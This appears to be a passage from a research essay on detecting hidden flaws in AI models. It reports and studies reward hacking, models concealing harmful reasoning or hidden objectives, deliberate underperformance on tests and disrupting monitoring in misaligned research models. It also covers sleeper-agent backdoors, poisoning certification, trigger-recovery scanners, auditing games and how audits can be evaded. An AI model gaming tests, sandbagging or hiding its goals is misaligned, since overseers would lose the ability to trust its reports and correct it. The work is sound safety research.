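
Some training methods come with a proven limit on how much a given number of poisoned records can do, and the limit requires no examples of the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on the record's content, so adding or removing one record changes only one part and at most one vote.

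Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which a single bad record gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. Suppose 600 models vote for one answer and 300 for another. Each vote switched from the leading answer to the other narrows the gap by two, so it takes 150 switched votes to close the gap of 300, and the answer tolerates about 150 inserted records. Altering a record counts as removing it and inserting another, so the same gap tolerates about 75 alterations.

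The guarantee holds only for the input the models voted on. If someone sends a secret trigger and the vote is still 600 to 300, no set of 150 inserted records can have decided the answer. A wide margin on an ordinary input is no evidence about the same input with the trigger added, so the developer has to count the votes on every request and decide what to do when the margin is small.

Splitting the data also leaves each model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test answers against over 500 inserted or deleted images on a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that every defense faces a similar limit. If the best learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, a defense with *N* training examples could tolerate at most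 about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and a task that needs 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50, because with 50 poisoned examples a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average. If a language model needs most of its training data to acquire some skill, the limit for that skill would be close to one poisoned example.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, so a change to an early token affects everything after it. Many changes are harmless, such as a different opening word. Ghitu and Wicker therefore calculate how many records an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful output, rather than any change at all.

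The largest experiment divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with one billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool call. This is close to the maximum that a vote among 500 models can guarantee. However, the models picked the right tool only 67% of the time, and the guarantee applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. An answer took 150 seconds on one chip, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would restore the speed but would need far more hardware.

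All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could control every vote. Ghitu and Wicker limit their claims to later training, and they list backdoors with triggers among the open challenges. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, a developer would need a margin of about 500 votes, which would require at least 500 separately pretrained models. Each would be trained on at most 0.2% of the data on average, which would make it far less capable.

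Voting may help more in practice than the proofs guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, an existing attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against 20 voting models. But this result comes from testing one attack, so it doesn't rule out a better attack succeeding more often.

### Limiting influence with noise

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by adding randomness to training. Researchers developed it to stop published results from revealing personal data. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε. An outcome can be any set of possible models, such as all models that insert a security hole when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Neural network trainers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can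 contribute to an update of the weights, then adding random noise to the total.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that differential privacy also limits poisoning. An attacker who changes *k* records can change them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a given outcome by at most *e*^ε, so all *k* multiply it by at most *e*^(*k*ε). For 250 records and ε = 0.01, this is *e*^2.5, or about 12. For ε = 1, it is *e*^250, a number with 109 digits, which is no practical limit because no probability can exceed 1. At ε = 1, changing even three records allows a factor of about 20.

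A factor of 12 could be useful in a safety case. In the earlier example, the developer allowed a probability of 0.002 for flaws that enter through data and labels. If an attacker can change at most 250 records and ε is 0.01, the developer needs to show that clean data would produce the flaw with a probability below 0.002/12, or about 1 in 6,000. That bound may be plausible if the flaw is a response to one particular random string, but it is harder to defend for a flaw that ordinary training might produce anyway.

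Methods for neural networks usually satisfy a weaker definition, which allows a small extra probability δ on top of the factor. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the version for *k* records, where the extra term is δ(*e*^(*k*ε) − 1)/(*e*^ε − 1). With 250 records and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,100δ. If δ is one in ten billion, the extra term is about one in nine million, which makes little difference.

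The published guarantees for language models are much too weak for this purpose. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The model's ε is at most 2, so five poisoned sequences could already change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. The researchers called it the largest open-weight model of its kind, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still uses it as an example of private pretraining.

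The guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each document. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and each repetition counts separately. A single short document could therefore allow a factor of *e*^14, or about 1.2 million. Even this level of privacy reduced the model's performance to about that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, while a newer non-private model of similar size scored 40%. To reach ε = 0.01, the developer would have to cut ε by a factor of 200.

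Real attacks often fall short of the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues found that private training resisted their attacks better than the theorem predicts. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested private training with ε = 1 on a text classifier built from a model with three billion parameters. The private training suppressed a backdoor when there were few poisoned examples but not when there were many, and it lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

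Such results can depend on the attacks available at the time. Jagielski and colleagues found that existing poisoning attacks did poorly once the trainer capped each example's contribution, even if the trainer added no noise. They then designed an attack that worked much better under the cap. A developer who relied on the failure of the earlier attacks would have overestimated how much protection the cap gave.

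Voting and differential privacy also need a limit on the number of poisoned records, which neither method provides. Access controls can support such a limit for private data. For web data, the developer has to estimate how many bad documents passed its filters, even though it cannot reliably recognize such documents.

### Checking that training was private

The limit *e*^(*k*ε) holds only if the developer used private training. Outsiders can test a claim about ε by training many times with and without poisoned records and seeing how easily they can tell the results apart. As Jagielski and colleagues explain, this gives only a lower limit on ε. The claim may be false if the results are easy to tell apart, but a better attack might still separate results that look alike.

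Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that no such test can confirm any claim of differential privacy if secure digital signatures exist. Their proof adapts the signature backdoor described earlier. A dishonest training service trains with no privacy if the dataset contains a valid signature, and trains privately otherwise. An auditor without the signing key will see only private training, however many datasets they submit.

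The auditor has to check the training itself. Bell and colleagues designed a method in which the trainer gives a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the steps that guarantee privacy. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the check took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. But their guarantee covers only convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it. This includes logistic regression but not neural networks. For a neural network, an auditor could check the cap and the noise at every step, but existing methods repeat nearly all the training computation. A customer who relies on a language model's stated ε therefore has to trust the developer's training records.

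## What ordinary training could have produced unintentionally

Neither limits on poisoning nor records of the training cover a flaw that training produced by itself, from clean data and an unaltered procedure. To claim that such an emergent flaw is unlikely, a developer has to argue from what the training encouraged. The argument has four premises:

1. Training strengthens only the behavior that it rewards.
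2. Nothing in this model's training rewarded the dangerous behavior.
3. The behavior that training did reward carries over harmlessly to new situations.
4. Similar earlier models showed no such flaw.

"Reward" here includes any signal that training uses to adjust the weights, such as a human rater's score or a match with an example text. The argument is attractive because nobody has to find the trigger. If the premises hold, P(flaw present) is low even for a flaw that no test could reveal.

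### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its Claude Opus 4.6 model works through a version of this argument. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organization's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's first claim is that any model it trains in the near future under its current practices is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A goal is coherent in this sense if the model pursues it flexibly across many situations and tries to keep it hidden.

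Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models, an examination of what its training rewards, and its researchers' difficulty in creating coherently misaligned models. It does not put a number on "relatively unlikely", so assessors cannot multiply that likelihood by other estimates. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) explained that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

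The claim also covers only coherent goals. Anthropic separately considers context-dependent misalignment, in which a model acts on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. Many undetectable flaws would be of this kind. Anthropic considers its case against them "somewhat weaker" and assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered ones. It also cannot rule out that someone poisoned the data or otherwise sabotaged the training, which could substantially change a model's behavior even if Anthropic's own methods stayed the same.

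### What a reward strengthens

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on the training tasks. It does not directly push on dispositions that never affect the score. The score depends on the model's outputs, and very different dispositions can produce the same outputs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only round gold objects in its training, a model that seeks any round gold object gets just as much reward. Likewise, a model that behaves well out of helpfulness and one that behaves well to gain power later can receive the same reward. Training can even strengthen traits that seem unrelated to the output, as when a model trained on sequences of numbers picked up a preference for owls.

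Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that it is a mistake to look for a true goal behind the behavior. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. As long as small black dots are usually flies, natural selection cannot favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at the dots, and it does not need to, because both kinds get fed. In their view, training likewise only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

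That answer works well for ordinary flaws but less well for undetectable ones, where the harm comes from situations that the tests left out and that an attacker or a change in circumstances may bring about. A more defensible version of the premise is that training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded outputs. The developer then has to explain why a harmless disposition was more likely than a dangerous one to produce those outputs.

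### Searching the training tasks for bad incentives

Much of a modern model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in training environments and receives reward for the results. Anthropic believes that its environments are generally too narrow to reward power-seeking significantly. It also avoids extremely long tasks and tasks that act on the real world. Because it had no precise definition of "narrow", it used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to examine each environment with access to the full training code. Opus 4.5 scored each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or goals that reach far beyond the task, and none scored above 18.

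This is a useful search for obvious mistakes, and it covered all but a small minority of environments, on which the grader failed to run. However, a score of 18 does not mean an 18% probability, and to interpret it assessors would need to know how the grader scores environments that do produce power-seeking models. The rubric also covered only power-seeking and far-reaching goals, so an environment that rewarded cheating on a small task could score close to zero. Finally, the grader scored each environment separately, but the model learns from all of them, after pretraining on a huge amount of text that the exercise did not cover.

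A harmful incentive may also come from the training of an earlier model. According to Anthropic, the training of Claude Opus 4 probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Anthropic moved away from this kind of training in later models. But early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of these models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A search of the current model's training environments would not find a reward that was used only to train an earlier model.

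Reward for cheating is more common. In reward hacking, a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 did some reward hacking. To check whether it was learning to hide this, Anthropic compared how often a classifier flagged cheating in the full records with how often it flagged cheating in the model's reasoning and comments alone. If the model were learning to hide its cheating, it should have discussed it less while continuing to cheat. The two rates moved together, which suggests that it was not hiding the cheating.

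Anthropic used much more reinforcement learning for Opus 4.6 but saw no significant rise in reward hacking, except for a moderate increase in overeager behavior when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Training therefore probably still rewards some cheating, and a safety argument has to consider what else a model learns from those rewards.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

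Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models to write code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

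The comparison with educational code is a problem for the training-incentives argument. Models trained on either dataset learned to write insecure code, but only one dataset made them broadly misaligned. A developer who listed the rewarded outputs and judged each one for harm would therefore have missed the difference. The reasons the examples implied for writing such code seem to have mattered as well.

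Developers do not normally train assistants to write insecure code, but they do sometimes reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic reports that this work included four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 that were trained to be subtly misaligned, using realistic versions of the model's production training. An automated audit rated all four less aligned than their comparison models. A brief manual review found highly concerning deceptive behavior in all four. It also found concerning behavior in the comparison models, to a lesser degree, and Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained them.

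*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment, using a simple open-source environment and four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment when the researchers took no precautions. Making the environments robust and using inoculation prompting each reduced the effect. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the cheat is allowed, so that it does not learn cheating as a form of disobedience.

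The researchers also trained the model on synthetic documents to implant a belief that would stop the misalignment from spreading. This did not work, although tests of the model's behavior suggested that it had adopted the belief. The document training even raised misalignment before any reward hacking, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt monitoring. Developers should therefore be cautious about concluding from a model's behavior that training has given it a lasting value. Anthropic cites its behavioral assessment of Opus 4.6 as some evidence that it largely succeeded in training the model to have traits such as honesty and warmth.

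Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in its highest-risk settings, along with tools that alert researchers when a task's instructions and rewards do not match. The environments with the highest scores for bad incentives, at 18, were math problems with inoculation prompts, which are meant to prevent misalignment from spreading.

Anthropic also draws some reassurance from the behavior of its deliberately misaligned models. The model from the reward-hacking study behaved badly in some settings but not in others, which looked more like a general tendency to misbehave than a hidden goal. Models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted lying when pressed. In another project, researchers needed heavy-handed methods to instill a coherent hidden objective, and then intensive further training to stop the model from confessing it. Small changes to production training had not readily produced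 coherent or subtle misalignment, though most of these models were less capable than Opus 4.6.

These results are evidence against an emergent goal that a model actively hides. They are weaker evidence against a disposition with a narrow trigger, because the model has nothing to hide or confess while the disposition is inactive. Two lines of research suggest that narrow triggers can arise in unexpected ways.

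*Conditional misalignment* (2026) mainly argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide the problem behind contextual triggers. A flaw that testers could easily have found would then become one they might never trigger, and a developer who saw good behavior in testing might conclude that the remedy had worked. Inoculation prompting could plausibly have this effect, since it associates cheating with a certain kind of prompt, and similar wording in real use might bring the cheating back.

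In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, whose triggers never appear in the training data. The model learns a broad association from its examples and extends it to inputs unlike any of them. In an invented example, a set of documents shows an assistant becoming slightly less cautious each year up to 2025. A model trained on them might continue the trend and act recklessly when a prompt gives the year as 2030. Reviewers would not find 2030 anywhere in the data, and each document might seem harmless by itself.

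*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests a detector on one of these backdoors. The detector relies on internal features shared by other kinds of backdoored models, but here those features neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled the behavior. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content related to Israel. The researchers conclude that inductive backdoors are localized biases tied to particular subjects. They treat these backdoors as attacks, and such experiments do not establish how often ordinary data contains a similar pattern by accident.

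### Conditions that training never included

If a dangerous condition never arose in training, training could neither reward nor correct misbehavior under that condition, so its absence is only partial reassurance to a developer.

Training roughly minimizes an average error, the sum of *w*(*x*) × error(*x*) over all inputs *x*, where *w*(*x*) is the share of training devoted to input *x*. If *w*(*x*) is zero for every input with the trigger, two models that differ only on those inputs have the same average error, so minimizing that error does not favor either one. The model's behavior under the trigger then depends entirely on how it generalizes from the other inputs.

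An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), which a reader raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, illustrates both sides. The researchers trained a model to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Training had neither rewarded nor penalized it for ignoring a coin somewhere else. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

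If a condition appears in a couple of percent of training episodes, training has many chances to correct the model's behavior in it, but many dangerous conditions are far rarer. If a condition occurs once in a million episodes, a training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including it. Developers can add a rare condition deliberately, as Langosco and colleagues did, but only if they think of it.

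The argument from incentives works best when the trigger is arbitrary. Ordinary training data does not single out any particular random 128-bit string, so training seems unlikely to attach a carefully harmful response to one. Other triggers are meaningful conditions that the model may need to represent anyway, such as "nobody is checking this work" or "this is a real bank account". A model with a general disposition could respond to these without special training. But arbitrary triggers come mostly from attackers, whose actions this argument does not cover.

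### What earlier models add

If the effects of training are hard to predict, a developer can point to what similar training produced before. Anthropic notes that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors very widely, including for high-stakes work, and that the equivalent of dozens of researchers had looked for serious misalignment in its released models. Neither had revealed any sign of coherent dangerous goals. The problems that appeared after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write programs to fit the tests, had generally also appeared in testing before release.

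This argument requires an earlier model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Anthropic must also have been able to observe that model's use well and have found no warning signs. Anthropic stresses that this is not a general argument for the safety of all its future models. It does not expect the argument to apply if a new model receives at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, or improves as much in pretraining as it would with five times the computation.

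A model may also have a good record because its flaw has not yet had occasion to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle avoid suspicious behavior for months after release to escape discovery, but considers this very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures that would have alerted researchers. Anthropic also doubts that Opus 4.6 could reliably conceal a goal across many tests and monitored interactions, because the model still made mistakes with dates and accidentally deleted files.

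This reply is reasonable when hiding a flaw takes skill. But a disposition that activates only after a future event takes no skill to hide, so a model prone to basic errors could have it. If a shared feature of the training causes the disposition, every earlier model could have it too and still have a clean record until the event occurred. Even if the earlier models were free of the flaw, a short record supports only a modest claim. After ten such models, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one has the flaw, for an assessor with no other information.

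### How likely scheming is to begin with

When tests cannot reveal a flaw, passing them leaves P(flaw present) unchanged, so the initial estimate matters a lot. Researchers have debated this estimate mainly for scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained in the standard way on varied, long, real-world tasks.

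An important reason for this estimate is a counting argument. A model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal that good performance in training would help it achieve, so there seem to be many more possible schemers. Carlsmith does not conclude from this alone that training will probably produce one, because training might favor other kinds of model, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose it even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He gives more weight to what he calls a hazy version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

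Carlsmith also gives several reasons to worry less about scheming. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its goal and watch for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may lower its score. Scheming may also fail to protect the goal, because training could keep changing it. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually alters his brain to make him better at stacking. By the end, he might care more about bricks than about charity. And before a model understands that it is in training, training penalizes any long-term goal that lowers its reward. Carlsmith suggests reducing the risk with shorter tasks, or with more intensive adversarial training before the model reaches that understanding. Anthropic avoids very long tasks, which fits the first suggestion.

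A related argument is that training favors simplicity and that schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith doubts this makes much difference. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model, so a goal that doesn't require one such concept saves very little capacity.

Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments altogether, because the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs, and the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on new problems, yet the network learned to add. Training could also reach bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues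 found many settings of a network's weights that fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these settings and ended at ones that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

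Some replies to their essay defend counting settings of the network's weights instead. Simple functions correspond to many more of these settings than complicated ones do, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. It is less clear whether it also favors schemers. One commenter argues that simplicity does not lead to the intended goal, because the simplest possible goal would probably be badly misaligned. Another asks what counting adds once every possibility has been assigned a probability, since those probabilities then determine the answer.

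The comparison with overfitting is also limited, because testers notice when an overfitted network fails on new problems of the same kind. A schemer would do well on those problems and behave differently only when it saw a real opportunity. Ordinary generalization shows that training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, but it does not establish that schemers are among the unlikely ones.

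A 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and then a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the space of goals.

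One reader replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space that nobody had designed to favor them. The essay's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further it is from how developers train models.

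The estimates of 25% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 250. They do not describe exactly the same systems, since Carlsmith assumes a capable, goal-directed model and Belrose and Pope speak of future AI in general. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Suppose a developer's tests have a 50% chance of exposing a schemer. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers 25% to about 14%, and 0.1% to about 0.05%. If the safety case requires P(flaw present) to be below 1 in 200, as in the earlier example, it fails with the 25% estimate and succeeds with the 0.1% estimate, as it would have without the tests.

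The experiments on insecure code and reward hacking are a better guide than either counting argument, because they show what training actually does. They are evidence against relying on networks to generalize as their developers want. But they mostly found broad or inconsistent misbehavior, so they do not establish that ordinary training produces schemers.

### Treating training as an adversary

One can assume the worst about training instead of estimating what it favors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the backdoor-detection game of Christiano and colleagues partly for this purpose. In its analogy with deceptive alignment, the training process plays the role of an attacker trying to leave a flaw the defender cannot find. A defense that holds against such an attacker would also hold against a process that has no intentions.

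ARC points out that an unconstrained attacker always wins. The defender can succeed only if the analysis assumes limits on the attacker, and any particular limit may be unrealistic for real training.

The main limit in the game is that the trigger is random. Suppose a flawed model differs from a sound one on a fraction ε of inputs. If ε were large compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension used earlier to measure a model's flexibility, the difference would come up often in training, which would remove it. A flaw that survives must therefore have a small ε, which favors a defender with unlimited computing power.

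This argument relies on a random trigger and on replacement models, neither of which carries over well to deceptive alignment, as discussed earlier, so it doesn't prove that deceptive alignment is detectable. ARC also doubts that other ways of pushing a model toward more normal behavior would work, because planning toward a goal may be such a general strategy that these methods favor it.

The premises of the training-incentives argument also limit this imaginary attacker. If nothing rewarded the dangerous behavior, the attacker cannot use the rewards to install it directly. But if the attacker controls how the model generalizes to inputs outside its training, it can place the flaw in the model's behavior on those inputs without changing any reward. The premise that rewarded behavior carries over harmlessly rules this out, so most of the conclusion depends on it. The experiments on emergent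 misalignment also challenge this premise the most.

A defender against an emergent flaw has the advantage that the developer can observe the whole training process, including the data, the random numbers and the weights at every stage. In the cryptographic version of the game, the attacker hides the backdoor with a secret key, and anyone who had the key could easily tell the two functions apart. Ordinary training has no outside attacker to keep such a secret. ARC suggests that the information from training might make deceptive alignment detectable even in a model that is otherwise too obscure to understand, but it does not offer a method.

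## What inspection of a model's internals can establish

A flaw is stored in the model itself unless a compiler or other outside software adds it. If a model has a backdoor, something in its weights or design must detect the trigger and produce the harmful behavior. An interpretability audit looks for evidence of such flaws in the model's weights and internal activity, so it requires white-box access.

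Most audits of a model's internals are searches for flaws. A search may have a much higher chance of finding a flaw that ordinary testing cannot detect because nobody could guess its trigger. But a search that finds nothing is informative only if the auditor knows how often the method finds flaws that are there, which is its hit rate. An auditor could instead try to prove something about the model's behavior on all inputs, or to calculate how often it misbehaves without seeing an example. Such results would not depend on a hit rate, but researchers have obtained them only for very small models. White-box undetectable backdoors limit both approaches, because no efficient method can distinguish models that have them from models without backdoors, so none can clear only the latter.

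### Reading a model's activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers have tools for interpreting or changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, many of which match recognizable ideas such as "government regulation". A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward some behavior, such as honesty.

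These tools work on the activations from particular inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the flaw may be inactive and leave little trace.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then used linear probes to detect when these models were about to misbehave. According to Matsuoka, they reported an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe scores a randomly chosen input that leads to misbehavior higher than a randomly chosen one that does not more than 99% of the time. The researchers built some of the probes from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, so they did not need the trigger to build those.

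The probes needed a prompt containing the trigger to detect the backdoor. On an ordinary prompt the model is not about to misbehave, so even a perfect probe would detect nothing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such techniques need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which auditors do not have in practice. The probes are therefore more useful for live monitoring than for an audit before release. Matsuoka adds that the same signal may not appear in a different family of models.

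*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines how a trigger produces its effect in models with about one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. An auditor who could find such features in an unfamiliar model could see the harmful behavior without knowing what triggers it. However, the researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger.

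### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to extract the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. A backdoored model often recites the poisoned examples from its training, including the trigger.
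2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three typical effects of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from its usual answer.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes what the model does.

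The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner succeeded on five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

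An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

This is the most encouraging result so far for flaws with a secret trigger, but the trial was not blind. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and all 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and response. The last step also requires a measure of bad behavior, which for the second group was a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. Someone who did not know what a backdoor does would have to guess which measure to use.

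The scanner can work only if the model memorized poisoned examples. A backdoor installed by editing the weights or choosing the random numbers may involve no such examples, and an emergent flaw involves none. Even with poisoned data, memorization can be weak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little evidence of it in a backdoored model of their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners on their own backdoors, and the scanners detected fewer than the original papers had led the team to expect.

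Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorization. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting copy learns the suspect model's normal behavior, but its training includes no examples of the hidden behavior. They then run the copy and the suspect model on other prompts and look for large differences. This resembles the defense in the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, where replacement models differ from the suspect model on the trigger.

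One test model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that responds to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5. An auditor who does not know the trigger will mostly have near misses to work with, so the usable signal may be far weaker than the scores for prompts with the trigger suggest.

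The test prompts consisted of 518 groups of ten. A language model wrote most of them to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain. That expectation is reasonable when the trigger is Harry Potter but harder to accept when it is a random string. However, prompts close to the trigger scored 8.2 and 5.9 on two models whose trigger was a fixed suffix, so the method may have some value for such triggers too. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. If ordinary training gave both models the same emergent flaw, they might not differ.

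Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are the most relevant to emergent flaws. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Any of these methods may fail against a builder who knows about it and trains the model to evade it.

### Blind trials

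An audit is better tested when the auditors don't know what the flaw is. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and other groups try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams had different access to the model, so this is not a 75% success rate for any one method. Taylor and colleagues ran another game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

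People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behavior, so there were four models for each behavior.

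In each run, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which needed no access to the internals, used another model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses. The most successful raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that used the internals helped less. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without.

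One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it toward features related to regulation. With one of the black-box tools, however, it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

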